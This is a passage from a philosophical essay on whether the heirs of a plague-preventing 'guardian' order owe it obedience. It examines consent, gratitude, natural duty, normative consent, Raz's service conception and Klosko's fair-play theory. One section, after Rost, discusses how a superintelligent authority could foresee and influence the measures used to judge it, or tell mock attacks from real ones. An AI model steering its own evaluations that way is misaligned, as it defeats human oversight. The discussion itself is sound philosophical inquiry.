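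Walker himself gives the example of a committee member who feels he should not vote against his benefactor's interests, but whose duty to the wider good will almost always outweigh that feeling. Klosko replies that a duty that gives way so easily is not what anyone means by political obligation. Walker's defence was that committee duties are exceptional, but Powell also concludes that gratitude gives only weak support to a duty to obey. Klosko adds that research on why people pay their taxes had ignored gratitude. This is less persuasive, because it may show only what researchers thought to ask, and because people can owe gratitude they don't feel.

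### A rescuer who expects obedience

If a man pulls you out of a river and then announces that you must obey him from now on, you owe him some thanks but not obedience. In a later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons writes that benefactors are "not specially entitled" to decide what counts as a fitting return. Klosko goes further and says that a benefactor cannot demand repayment at all. If your neighbour helps you mend your car, it would usually be inappropriate even to offer him money. Claudia Card therefore compares a grateful person to a trustee of someone's goodwill rather than a debtor.

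Klosko also points out that people often take on serious obligations of gratitude by accepting a gift. Someone who doesn't want the relationship that comes with the gift can say, "I can't accept that." An heir cannot refuse a guardian's protection this way, because the guardian will protect her anyway.

If the founders offered protection in return for obedience, they were proposing a trade, which needs the agreement of both sides. If they meant the protection as a gift, the heirs may owe them thanks but not obedience. If they built the guardian mainly to have their rules obeyed after their deaths, they acted for their own ends, and by Simmons's second condition the heirs do not owe them gratitude either.

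The guardian's supporters could reply that it does not ask for obedience in return for anything. A surgeon who tells a patient to lie still is not asking to be repaid, because lying still is part of how the operation works. Inspections are likewise part of how Guardian B's protection works, so demanding them need not make the protection less of a gift. This fairly describes many of its rules. But the patient lies still because moving would be dangerous, and he would have the same reason if he felt no gratitude to the surgeon.

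## Could the heirs be bound without consent or benefit?

An heir, like the surgeon's patient, may have reasons to comply that don't depend on anything she has agreed to or received. If disobeying would endanger other people, she owes it to them to obey, even if they have never done anything for her. This would be a natural duty, like the duty not to injure people or the duty to help someone in serious trouble when helping is not much of a burden. Several philosophers have tried to base a duty to obey on natural duties, and if one of them has succeeded, it hardly matters whether the heirs have a debt to anyone.

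### How much danger is enough?

The duty not to injure people may require more under a guardian than in ordinary life, because the stakes are larger. Suppose our biologist is almost sure her DNA machine is harmless, but each year there is one chance in a billion that a thief uses it to make a virus that kills everyone. With eight billion people, that is eight deaths a year on average. If registering the machine would remove most of this risk, failing to spend an afternoon on the forms seems reckless, whether or not a rule requires them.

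Harmless machines may be rarer than their owners think. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion risk, and taking such small risks seriously everywhere could justify forbidding almost anything, including school chemistry lessons. The argument also applies only where registering makes people safer. If the inspectors never read the forms, it gives her no reason to fill them in. Under guardian A, the duty not to endanger people requires her to leave the machinery alone. Under guardian B, it requires her to follow many of the rules, but only because of what each rule achieves.

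### Just institutions that "apply to us"

Rawls wanted a duty that reached further, so once he had given up fair play as the basis of ordinary citizens' duties, he relied on a natural duty with two parts. First, people must comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and do their share in them. Second, where there are no just institutions, people must help to set them up if doing so would be only a small burden. He put no such limit on the burden of complying with existing institutions.

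If guardian B is just, the biologist must therefore register her machine, even if it is harmless, because registering is her share. This is close to a general duty to obey, and it applies even though she was born under the order. Guardian A assigns her no share, so she only has to support it by not interfering.

Simmons asks what it means for an institution to "apply" to someone. He imagines that some people in Montana found an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which uses members' dues to circulate papers, create jobs and pay unemployment benefits, and treats everyone fairly. One day it expands eastward and sends Simmons a bill. The Institute applies to him in the sense that he is a philosopher, but surely he doesn't have to pay. It might apply in a stronger sense if he had joined or accepted its benefits, but then consent or fair play would explain why he had to pay. A guardian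 that announces it will protect the whole world and issues a list of rules looks much like the Institute.

### New Zealanders and Frenchmen

Waldron (1993) gives the best answer to Simmons in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*. An institution can be just in how it treats people, and it can also be just by doing something justice requires. The Institute is just only in how it treats people, since justice doesn't require anyone to give philosophers extra help. But if the people in Montana had set up the only effective organisation for the homeless, and the homeless were entitled to more than the state gave them, Waldron thinks we might have to send the cheque. He admits this is uncomfortable, but suspects the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice. Preventing plagues is much more like helping the homeless than like helping philosophers.

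Waldron also explains why people owe more to some just institutions than to others. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, and French officials then obstructed New Zealand's investigation. The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and had probably gained nothing from them, but the obstruction was still wrong. Waldron concludes that everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions. New Zealanders have a further duty to accept their institutions' supervision, because those institutions exist to settle their claims against one another. Accepting supervision means letting officials decide disputes about what the rules require.

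Critics of natural duty usually ask why a person should support her own country's institutions and not some more deserving country's. This objection doesn't apply to a worldwide guardian, since everyone is in the New Zealanders' position. Under guardian A, however, there is nothing to supervise, so the heirs owe it only what the French officials owed New Zealand, while under guardian B they would have to accept inspection.

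This gives our biologist a good reason to register. Waldron follows Immanuel Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side must enter a common legal order. Even well-meaning people are not safe from one another if each does what seems right to him. She may be right that her machine is safe, but her neighbours have only her word for it, just as she has only their word about their machines. If they all need someone to settle which machines are safe, being sure about her own doesn't exempt her. The duty seems to cover everything the guardian must settle to keep people safe, but not its other orders.

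For Waldron, the organisation must be able to do its job, and there must be some reason to support it over its rivals. It is usually enough that one organisation is dominant and unchallenged, though popular support can also single one out. That support only identifies which organisation people have a duty to obey, and a majority is enough, so this isn't consent theory again. A guardian that prevented anyone from building a rival would make itself dominant and unchallenged, so it would meet the second condition too easily.

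The requirement of justice is harder to meet. Waldron says most of us think an institution is just only if the people under it can settle their disagreements by voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano similarly argues that only democratic institutions let people who disagree about justice be sure that others are treating them as equals. So if the heirs could never amend the guardian's rules, they would probably have no duty to accept its supervision, though they would still have to avoid endangering people.

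Lecture notes from Pomona College suggest, on Simmons's behalf, that states themselves wrote the principles they claim the right to administer, just as the Institute wrote its own rules. This reply has some force against a guardian's particular limit on DNA strands, but guardians did not create the need to prevent plagues. Simmons also argues that a related Kantian view has an absurd implication: if one liberal democracy took over another by force and gave the conquered people full citizenship, they would at once have a duty to obey it. This does seem wrong for people who had their own government a week earlier. It seems less absurd for their great-grandchildren, who would have had no more say if their ancestors had voted for the takeover.

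### Rescue at a reasonable cost

Wellman starts from the duty to rescue. Without a state, he argues, people would be in terrible danger, and a state can protect them only if it can make nearly everyone comply. Each person must therefore do her share of rescuing the others. Because he objects to paternalism, he leaves her own gain out of the argument.

Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replies that Wellman's state also decides what people need, since it rescues them without asking. His more serious objection concerns how much rescuers must sacrifice. April must pull Bob out of a swimming pool even if it ruins her shoes, but Dan need not enter a burning building that may collapse on him. Duties of rescue seem to require only limited sacrifice, whereas states demand heavy taxes and military service.

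Wellman answers that when we count the burden of a rescue, we should subtract what the rescuer gets back. If Bob will pay for the shoes, April has less of an excuse not to rescue him. But she gets the money only if she rescues him, while a conscript in a large country enjoys its defence whether or not he serves. Klosko seems right to conclude that the benefit of defence doesn't reduce the burden of serving.

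For our biologist, registering a machine is a sacrifice little greater than April's shoes. Giving up ten years of research is a far greater sacrifice, and it is doubtful that a duty of rescue could require it. It is also unclear whom she would be rescuing. Bob is in the water and April is the only person there, but no particular person depends on one more registration. Wellman deals with this by adding a principle of fairness. The rescue is a joint task, and someone who follows her own judgement while others have given up theirs takes advantage of them. Under guardian B, the biologist would then have to obey the rules that the rescue depends on, as long as the burden on her wasn't too great. Guardian A carries out the rescue alone, so she would only have to keep out of its way.

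### Is fair play a natural duty in disguise?

Wellman adds fairness to a natural duty. Simmons suspects that Klosko adds a natural duty to fairness, and calls his account of fair play a "disguised Natural Duty theory". Klosko holds that people who never accepted a benefit are still bound because the benefit is indispensable. Simmons thinks this shows that they are really bound because other people need the benefit and there is an unstated duty to help supply it. John Horton and Leslie Green have made similar criticisms.

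Klosko replies with a case in which Anne lives in a community whose members make sacrifices to defend it, and Ben lives outside the area they defend. Neither helps with the defence. Klosko thinks the members have a stronger complaint against Anne, because they have protected her. If the duty were simply to provide defence for people who need it, they could complain equally about both.

He also argues that natural duties don't specify whom to help. A man in El Paso, Texas, who wants to protect human rights could do more good across the border in Juárez than in Bangor, Maine, yet he is supposed to support the institutions he shares with Bangor. *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice* (Klosko, 1994) objects to Rawls's duty on the basis of the burdens it could impose. If the duty is limited to modest burdens, it cannot require military service. If it has no limit, self-interested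 people would agree to it only in return for protection they couldn't do without. But they would then owe it to those who protect them, so it would no longer be a natural duty.

These are good objections to a duty to benefit people, but a duty not to endanger them is different. Suppose Ben lives in a sealed settlement on the Moon, where no plague from Earth could reach him and the guardian does nothing for him. He makes DNA and ships it to Earth, where a mistake could kill millions. The guardian's inspectors ask to check his shipments. Fair play gives him no reason to let them, since he has received nothing, but refusing would plainly be wrong, because he owes the check to the people his shipments could kill. Cost doesn't excuse him either. If he can't ship safely, he must stop, even if stopping ruins him. Klosko remarks in a footnote that a duty to avoid injustice, like Kant's, would probably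 deal more easily with the problem of cost.

Suppose the guardian also needs people to spend a day each year staffing checkpoints on Earth, and it already has more than enough of them. If our biologist skips her day, nobody is in any more danger. Her neighbours can still complain that they have taken their turns and she has not, and they have no such complaint about Ben. A natural duty doesn't seem to explain this part of Klosko's view.

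So Simmons seems right about most of what guardian B needs, because most of its rules stop people from endangering others. Klosko is right about how to share out work when one person's absence would make no difference. Our biologist's duty to register is a matter of safety if her registration makes anyone safer, and otherwise a matter of fairness.

### Refusals that don't count

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) argues that people can be under an authority as if they had agreed to it. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. Everyone accepts that consent given under threat has no force. Estlund proposes that a wrongful refusal can also lack force, so that Joe has to obey the attendant even if he refuses. He calls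 this normative consent.

The duty holds despite some of her mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages and he correctly believes they should secure the fresh water first, he should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. A guardian would need this kind of authority for the heirs to owe compliance with a limit on DNA strands that was slightly too low.

The idea also applies to people who were never asked for their consent. Estlund argues that if refusing would have made no difference to what they owed, they can't escape the duty merely because they never had the chance to refuse. But he doesn't think every wrongful refusal is void. Someone who has often borrowed your car may be wrong to refuse to lend you his, but you still may not take it. Estlund isn't sure where to draw the line, though he notes that when a refusal of authority is void, one person has a duty to obey,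 but nobody else gains permission to do anything. So even if our biologist had to obey an order to register, the inspectors would need another argument, presumably about danger, to justify entering her laboratory.

The Stanford encyclopedia reports Gopal Sreenivasan's suggestion that the duty to obey may follow directly from whatever makes it wrong to refuse. If Joe must agree because people are hurt and the attendant knows what to do, those facts may already require him to obey, in which case the imagined agreement adds nothing. In a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund replies that the duty to consent can be part of the explanation even though it has an explanation of its own. That is true, but it doesn't show that the duty to consent is a necessary part of the explanation.

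Frank (2016) makes a similar point in *Against Normative Consent*. If you have promised to lend your neighbours one garden tool a month, you still have to agree on which tool and when, but if you have already promised the hedge trimmer for a particular hour, nothing is left to agree to. Likewise, either an heir already has a duty to obey this guardian, and her consent is unnecessary, or she has a looser duty to help protect people, which she might meet by supporting some other arrangement. Under a worldwide guardian there may be no other arrangement to support, but she could still work towards one.

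Even if Estlund can answer both of them, he would still have to show that an heir would be wrong to refuse. Joe's emergency lasts a few hours, and afterwards the attendant has no claim on him. The heir would be accepting an authority for life, perhaps one that nobody could remove. Refusing might be wrong if guardian B's powers were narrow and people could amend its rules. In that case she would have to obey all its rules within its field, including some mistaken ones. If its powers were broad or people couldn't amend its rules, her refusal looks fairly reasonable. Guardian A gives no orders, so there is no authority for her to accept or refuse.

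### Doing better by obeying

On Raz's service conception of authority, a party has authority over someone if she would do better at acting on reasons she already has by following its directions than by relying on her own judgement. She needn't have agreed to anything or owe anything in return.

Suppose 1,000 biologists are each certain that her machine is harmless, and 990 of them are right. If they all rely on their own judgement, ten dangerous machines stay hidden, but inspectors can find them if everyone registers. The owners of those ten feel just as sure as everyone else, so each of the thousand has a reason to trust the rule over her own certainty. They all already have a reason not to endanger people, and the rule helps them act on it.

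Authority of this kind varies from person to person and from subject to subject. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Our biologist might likewise not be under the guardian's authority on the limit on DNA strands if she understood the risks better than it did. That is unlikely if the guardian is far more intelligent than any human. Her expertise wouldn't excuse her from registering, though, because a register that left out the experts would miss many of the machines that matter. Raz's account covers many of guardian B's rules, but it doesn't amount to a general duty to obey, and Raz rejected such a duty. Guardian A gives no directions that could help her, except perhaps to keep away from its equipment.

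### Judging a record that nobody can follow

To apply Raz's test, people have to judge an authority's results, though they don't have to understand its reasoning. Rost argues that this assumes "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of the rulers and the ruled. Legislators can judge a central bank because they can see whether inflation met its target, and their own economists can assess the bank's explanations. Rost thinks people could not judge a superintelligent authority this way, because it would change the world so much that they could hardly tell what would have happened without it. It could also foresee and influence the measures they used to judge it, and they might even need its help to know whether those measures captured what they cared about.

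Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but Rost expects that humans would be unable to understand some of a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it. One might object that a superhuman ruler is bound to fail standards designed for human ones. Rost replies that the standards don't rule out everything, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. Rost still considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimate rule by a superintelligence.

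The argument leaves open whether a guardian would meet Raz's condition. The heirs might do better by obeying the guardian, although none of them could confirm this. But it would be hard to blame an heir for disobeying an authority whose value she had no way to discover, and if she obeyed it on trust, she would be right only by luck.

A large difference in ability isn't always such an obstacle. A poor chess player can see who wins even if he can't follow a grandmaster's reasoning. A guardian's successes are harder to see. Rost suggests confining such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes, and perhaps having several that check one another. Mock attacks could test guardian B's inspections in this way, so the heirs might be able to confirm that registration works long before they could confirm that the whole order does. The heirs would learn little from these tests, though, if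 the guardian could tell them from real attacks.

Waldron's argument has the same problem as Raz's, because the heirs have to know that the order is effective and just. Joe can at least see that the flight attendant has a uniform and some idea of what she is doing. This problem affects the plain duty not to endanger people much less, because our biologist can know what an engineered virus would do without knowing anything about the guardian. If she doubts that the guardian works, she has more reason to be careful with her machine, since the guardian might not catch her mistakes.

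## If something is owed, must it be paid in obedience?

Suppose our biologist does have a debt of fairness to the neighbours whose restraint protects her. It still doesn't follow that she must register her machine or admit the inspectors. Someone who owes a friend a favour can usually choose how to return it. If the heirs have the same choice, fair play may give them a duty to do something for one another but no duty to obey. It would then fail as a theory of political obligation even if its defenders were right about everything else. (Under guardian A there is no such debt to repay.)

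### The runner who bakes cakes

Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown both make this objection with an example that Klosko (2025) tries to answer in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*. John runs on communal walkways that his neighbours clean together every Saturday. He refuses to join them but doesn't want to free ride, so each week he bakes cakes and leaves them at the community centre, where the cleaners enjoy them. His baking seems to correct the imbalance that makes free riding unfair. Zhu concludes that fairness may require a proportionate return but cannot, on its own, require that the return be obedience.

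Tosi (2016), in *Playing Fair and Following the Rules*, reports three answers from Zhu to the natural reply that the walkways would be filthy if everyone baked. First, schemes seldom depend on people whose only reason to contribute is fair play, so letting those people choose wouldn't ruin the schemes. Second, the reply is circular, since the bakers are to blame for the filth only if fairness required them to clean. Third, if the aim is just to keep the scheme going, it would be enough to permit the cleaners to make people help, without supposing that anyone has a duty to help.

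Zhu's first answer doesn't suit guardian B, because the scheme would depend almost entirely on heirs who never agreed to anything. The last answer fits rather well. Under the last answer, the guardian might be permitted to inspect a laboratory even though its owner had no duty to let it in.

Tosi thinks free riding is wrong because it is disrespectful, whatever its consequences. A free rider plans to break the rules and still enjoy what others produce by following them. If everyone did this, there would be nothing to enjoy, so he claims a liberty that the others cannot all have. Tosi thinks the same is true of someone who repays as he pleases. But the argument works better against a fare-dodger than against John. John might be willing to let any of the cleaners bake instead, as long as enough people kept cleaning, and to let the neighbours draw lots if too many wanted to bake. Everyone could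 act on that plan, but John can't claim to have won the draw, because nobody has held one.

### Klosko's answer

Klosko accepts that John's cakes look like a fair return. He contrasts John with Alicia, who lives in a country with a good army and must begin two years of military service at eighteen. She would rather make documentaries about the army's exploits.

He proposes two tests. The proportionality requirement is that a person's contribution must be roughly proportional to the sacrifices others have made for her. The benefit condition is that she must get at least as much from the scheme as she has to give. A demand can pass both tests and still be unfair. For example, Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees, which pleases her, and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. Even if painting is no more work than trimming, they chose a job they liked and gave her no say in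 hers.

It is often hard to know whether a return is proportionate. Suppose Dolores's neighbours take turns driving the children to school. She dislikes driving, so she writes a poem in their honour instead. She may consider this hard work, and one neighbour may love the poem while another would rather she had driven. Klosko cites research that people overrate their own performance and tend to judge moral questions in their own favour, and both biases make such disagreements worse. So even a well-meaning person who chose her own contribution could easily give too little, and the neighbours who judged it might be just as biased the other way.

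In small schemes, people can settle the matter by talking. Someone who wants to play the cello at a potluck supper instead of bringing a dish can ask the organisers, and stay at home if they say no. Talking helps less when the organisers can't withhold the benefit. Klosko's local public radio station asks listeners for $10 a month, but it can't cut off those who pay less, and it would have trouble showing that every listener gets $10 worth of pleasure. A listener who gives only what he thinks the programmes are worth may not be acting unfairly, even if the station would close should everybody do the same, because he could live without the station. Klosko (1998), in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, adds that losing the choice is itself a burden, and that a small benefit is unlikely to outweigh it.

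Alicia can't accept the collapse of the army the way the listener can accept the end of the broadcasts. In fairness she has to allow everyone else the choice she claims for herself, and if they all made films there would be no defence. She may reply that she claims the choice only while enough other people are serving. Klosko's answer is the most persuasive part of his article. Suppose the army needs only half of the adults who could serve. The rest don't have to serve, but that freedom is itself one of the scheme's benefits, so the country should share it out fairly, perhaps by a draft lottery, rather than let Alicia award it to herself.

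Klosko also argues that large undertakings need somebody to decide who does what. American factories made about 3 million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the war, while a fairly small aircraft industry grew and produced some 300,000 planes. He finds it inconceivable that this could have happened without the government's direction. Brown points out that such efforts also depend on scientists, wages and patriotism, much of which no law commands, so people can repay one another by contributing in those ways. Klosko replies that fair play concerns only the parts of the system where cooperating is a burden, and that the law determines what people owe in those parts.

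This seems too quick. A scientist who spends two badly paid years on a vaccine has also taken on a burden that protects others, and it isn't obvious why a conscript should ignore that burden. The argument from the lottery is better, because it explains why even a generous volunteer shouldn't choose her own exemption.

But somebody still has to judge what is fair, and if Alicia may be biased, so may the army. Klosko doubts that anyone can reliably find out who is right, so he looks for a fair way to decide instead. Because people disagree but need a common policy, and each has an interest in a policy that reflects her own values, he concludes that they should decide democratically, with an equal say for everyone. If Alicia loses the vote, she should accept the result because more people supported it, not because it is correct. During the Covid pandemic, Denmark largely locked down while Sweden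 stayed largely open. Klosko thinks that people could reasonably prefer either course, but that Danes and Swedes should each have followed their own leaders' rules.

### When the heirs have no vote

If the heirs could vote on guardian B's rules, our biologist would be in Alicia's position, and she couldn't replace inspection with something she liked better. If the guardian sets the terms alone, Klosko's argument loses its last step. He remarks in a footnote that the need for a fair scheme could immediately rule out undemocratic procedures. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* describes a similar view, that citizens have a duty to obey at least some democratic laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them. A guardian whose rules nobody can vote on can't claim obedience on that ground.

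The order's supporters could answer that it treats the heirs equally, since none of them has a vote, but the heirs could still object that the founders' preferences shaped it and theirs did not. Clara would have been no better off if her neighbours had ordered every newcomer to paint a firehouse, and she could have made the same objection.

The supporters might do better to present the guardian as an impartial judge. Klosko turns to voting because he thinks people can't reliably tell whether a poem is worth as much as a turn at the wheel. A guardian might measure what each heir gives up far more accurately than her neighbours could, and have no stake in the result.

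But this would help our biologist too. If the guardian could tell that some other contribution was proportionate, and that enough people would still accept inspection, most of Klosko's reasons for denying her a choice would no longer apply. The guardian could offer every heir a list of equivalent contributions and hold a draw when too many picked the same one. A guardian that judged well would therefore have less reason to insist on obedience. And when the heirs disagree about how much freedom to give up for a little more safety, there may be no right answer for even a perfect judge to find.

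Tosi (2017) argues in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy* that the rules of a scheme determine how its members must reciprocate, and that they can include rules for changing the rules. His account doesn't depend on a vote. William Edmundson had objected that if officials decree a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and everybody drives at 65, fairness requires people to drive at 65. Tosi replies that members must reciprocate one another's submission to the whole system, including the officials' power to set a new limit. A new rule can therefore bind people before anyone has benefited from it. Tosi suggests that fair play might explain a state's authority over later generations better than consent does, and a guardian's supporters need such an explanation.

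But submitting to someone's power to change the rules is also a burden, as Tosi says, though he leaves open how heavy it is. The burden may be modest where voters can reverse a bad change. Heirs who couldn't reverse anything could face demands that nobody can list in advance, and it is hard to say that a benefit outweighs an unknown burden. The founders could make the burden clearer by limiting the guardian to a short list of subjects. Without a vote or such a list, the heirs still seem to owe their neighbours a proportionate return in some form that helps, but not whatever the guardian asks for.

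### From plagues to bedtimes

A guardian's list of subjects might also grow. Klosko considered a similar problem in his 1987 article, after Brian Barry pointed out that Klosko's theory didn't oblige anyone to pay for discretionary goods such as roads. Klosko rejects the solution that enough of these goods together become indispensable. If it is wrong to make someone pay for one thing she doesn't need, it seems worse to make her pay for ten.

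He argues instead that it matters what else a scheme provides. An association that only sweeps streets can't require a bystander to contribute, but if a scheme that already supplies her with defence adds parks, she has to contribute to those as well, unless the whole package now burdens her more than it benefits her or has become unfair. The scheme's members must first prove that she owed them something, but once they have, the burden of proof shifts to her to show that the additions have cancelled her obligation.

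Suppose, in invented units, that guardian B's protection from plagues is worth 100 to our biologist and the burden of complying is 5, so she is 95 better off. The guardian then bans alcohol, which improves her health by 2 but reduces her pleasure by 6. She is still 91 better off, so the package passes Klosko's test and she has to obey the ban. The guardian could add 22 similar rules, about diet, driving and bedtimes, each leaving her 4 worse off, and she would still be 3 better off overall. If protection from extinction is worth far more than 100, there is almost no limit to what the guardian could add.

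Klosko's fairness requirement might stop the guardian sooner, especially since Klosko wants the additions to be chosen by fair procedures. Yet a ban that applied to everyone and that most voters supported could probably meet this requirement. That result is still hard to accept, and Klosko's later reasoning suggests what has gone wrong. He allows a scheme to decide what people must contribute because it might otherwise collapse and they can't do without what it supplies, but protection from plagues wouldn't collapse if people drank wine.

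He also relied on the fact that new burdens are usually hard to separate from old ones, as when a single tax pays for both soldiers and parks. He made an exception for particular tasks such as sweeping streets, which are easy to separate and, he thought, verge on forced labour. A ban on alcohol is just as easy to separate. So the argument might justify guardian C spending some of its taxes on parks, but it doesn't justify guardian B extending its rules from laboratories to kitchens. Closing bars for a month during an outbreak would be different because it would be part of the protection.

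### Does the debt forbid change?

Normore complained that fair play favours whatever scheme already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replied that people may still try to change a scheme they owe something to. Klosko's 1998 paper explains how this could work for an army. Before a country has decided how to defend itself, a citizen can propose volunteers instead of a draft, and neither method is necessary. Once the country has chosen the draft, the only alternative for the time being is no defence, so he must serve, but he can keep campaigning for volunteers.

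Normore's complaint would still hold against a guardian that nobody could amend. What the heirs may do also depends on how they try to bring about change.

Seeking reform within the rules breaks none of them, so it is compatible with whatever heirs owe. An heir can keep to the limit on DNA strands while arguing that it is too low. The guardian couldn't justify silencing her as fairness to her neighbours, who lose nothing when she argues.

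Open refusal does break a rule, though the encyclopedia suggests that civil disobedience might be a legitimate way to press for change. This conflicts with Klosko's advice to comply in the meantime, unless the reasons for refusing outweigh the debt, as he allows they sometimes can. People may suspect that a refuser only wants to save herself trouble. She could use John's method to show that she isn't trying to get out of her share, by publicly refusing inspection and spending an equal amount of time on other useful work.

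The heirs owe their debt to one another, so replacing the guardian with a different order isn't unfair to the guardian. But their neighbours depend on the present rules until the new order works, so reformers should follow those rules while they design and test it. A guardian would probably forbid them to build a new order, even for a test, so sensible founders would leave a procedure for a supervised handover.

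Sabotage takes protection away from people who have restrained themselves in return for it. It also exposes them to catastrophe, which would be wrong even if nobody owed anyone anything. Klosko mentions rioting and even revolution as possible remedies when a state falls short. But people can usually survive a few lawless weeks between governments, and they might not survive a week in which anyone could release a plague. Sabotage seems defensible only if the guardian has become more dangerous than what it prevents, and a saboteur who thinks so may be as biased as Alicia.

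### When the debt ends

Thomas Hobbes's classic answer about failed protection, in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651), is that subjects must obey a sovereign only as long as he has the power to protect them, because people can't give up the right to protect themselves when nobody else will. A single outbreak would presumably not release the heirs, since the guardian might still be able to prevent the next one. If it had lost that power for good, they would no longer owe it obedience.

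Under fair play, the heirs' obligation is to each other, so it may end at a different time from Hobbes's duty to obey the guardian. Suppose the guardian breaks down, but biologists all over the world keep locking up their dangerous samples as its rules required. Hobbes would release our biologist from obeying, but the others still make her safer, so she still owes them the same restraint. Or suppose the guardian becomes strong enough to find every dangerous machine without anyone's help. By Hobbes's rule she must obey it, since it protects her better than ever. But she no longer benefits from her neighbours' registrations, so she owes them nothing in return.

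Klosko agrees that fair-play obligations may lapse if a scheme fails to produce its benefits, but he says people should ordinarily presume that official measures work unless the decisions behind them are egregiously unfair or incompetent. He thinks a legitimate state deserves this deference. Heirs who have no vote, and no independent evidence that the guardian works, have much less reason to defer to it.

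An order can also lose its claim to obedience by distributing burdens unfairly. Tosi accepts that a new directive could make a whole scheme unfair, and that the scheme would then lose its authority. This may go too far if the directive concerns only a few people. It would be odd if one outrageous rule from the guardian about fishing allowed biologists to stop locking up samples. It seems more reasonable to release everyone from the outrageous rule, and to release the people it mistreats from other duties that rest only on fairness.

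What an heir owes is less clear if her burdens are fair but she loses more than she gains. Klosko's benefit condition would excuse her when a typical member of the community is in the same position, and Cullity would excuse her even if she were the only one. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, argues that both are wrong to require a net benefit, because a person can have a duty of fairness to share the burdens of a scheme that leaves her no better off. On this view, an heir who will die because the guardian banned research into her disease couldn't escape her duty just by showing that she loses more than she gains. She would have to show that the ban was unfair to her. Perhaps she could, but it seems harsh to require that of her.

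The debt under the old rules lasts until a better order is running and people's restraint under the old one no longer protects anybody. Merely thinking of a better alternative doesn't end it, because, as Tosi points out in his 2018 article, a scheme can be well worth its burdens without being the best one possible. Arneson would release the heirs sooner if the guardian blocked an alternative that really is much better. But they would still need some way to settle whether it is better, and a guardian that gave them no vote would have denied them the obvious way to do that.

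### An inspection refused

Suppose guardian B's inspectors arrive at our biologist's laboratory for their yearly eight-hour visit, and she won't let them in. Her only DNA machine lost an essential part last spring and can't make anything, so her refusal endangers nobody. She tells the inspectors that yearly visits to small laboratories waste everyone's time, and offers to spend forty hours teaching their trainees instead.

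Her teaching can't replace a visit, because a visit also lets her neighbours find out what is in her laboratory. They don't know about the missing part, as she does. If time were all that mattered, her offer would be generous and they might well prefer it. But if every owner who felt sure of her machine taught instead of being inspected, the inspectors would not find the dangerous ones among those machines.

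A better offer, which would serve the same purpose as the visit, would be to ask an engineer from another laboratory, whom her neighbours trust, to examine the machine and report to them. They would learn what they needed to know, and she would give up about as much privacy as they had given up. The only remaining complaint would be that she had chosen the method herself.

Whether that complaint is good depends on how the heirs came to have the rule. If they voted for yearly visits and could vote to end them, she should let the inspectors in and campaign for fewer visits, since other owners put up with visits they also think pointless. If the inspectors could safely skip fifty laboratories a year, she should enter a draw for those exemptions like everyone else. If the heirs never had a say, she still owes her neighbours the information, but she doesn't seem to owe it in this form. Tosi would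 presumably say she does, provided the burdens of the whole scheme are fair.

Suppose she turns down the engineer as well. She still endangers nobody, but she is keeping a privacy that her neighbours have given up, and they can fairly complain about it. The inspectors can't tell her from an owner who is hiding a working machine. They may therefore be right to go in, though their reason is the possible danger and not her debt. Once they have seen that the machine is broken, they have no reason to stay, but her neighbours could reasonably ask her to pay for the extra time the visit took.
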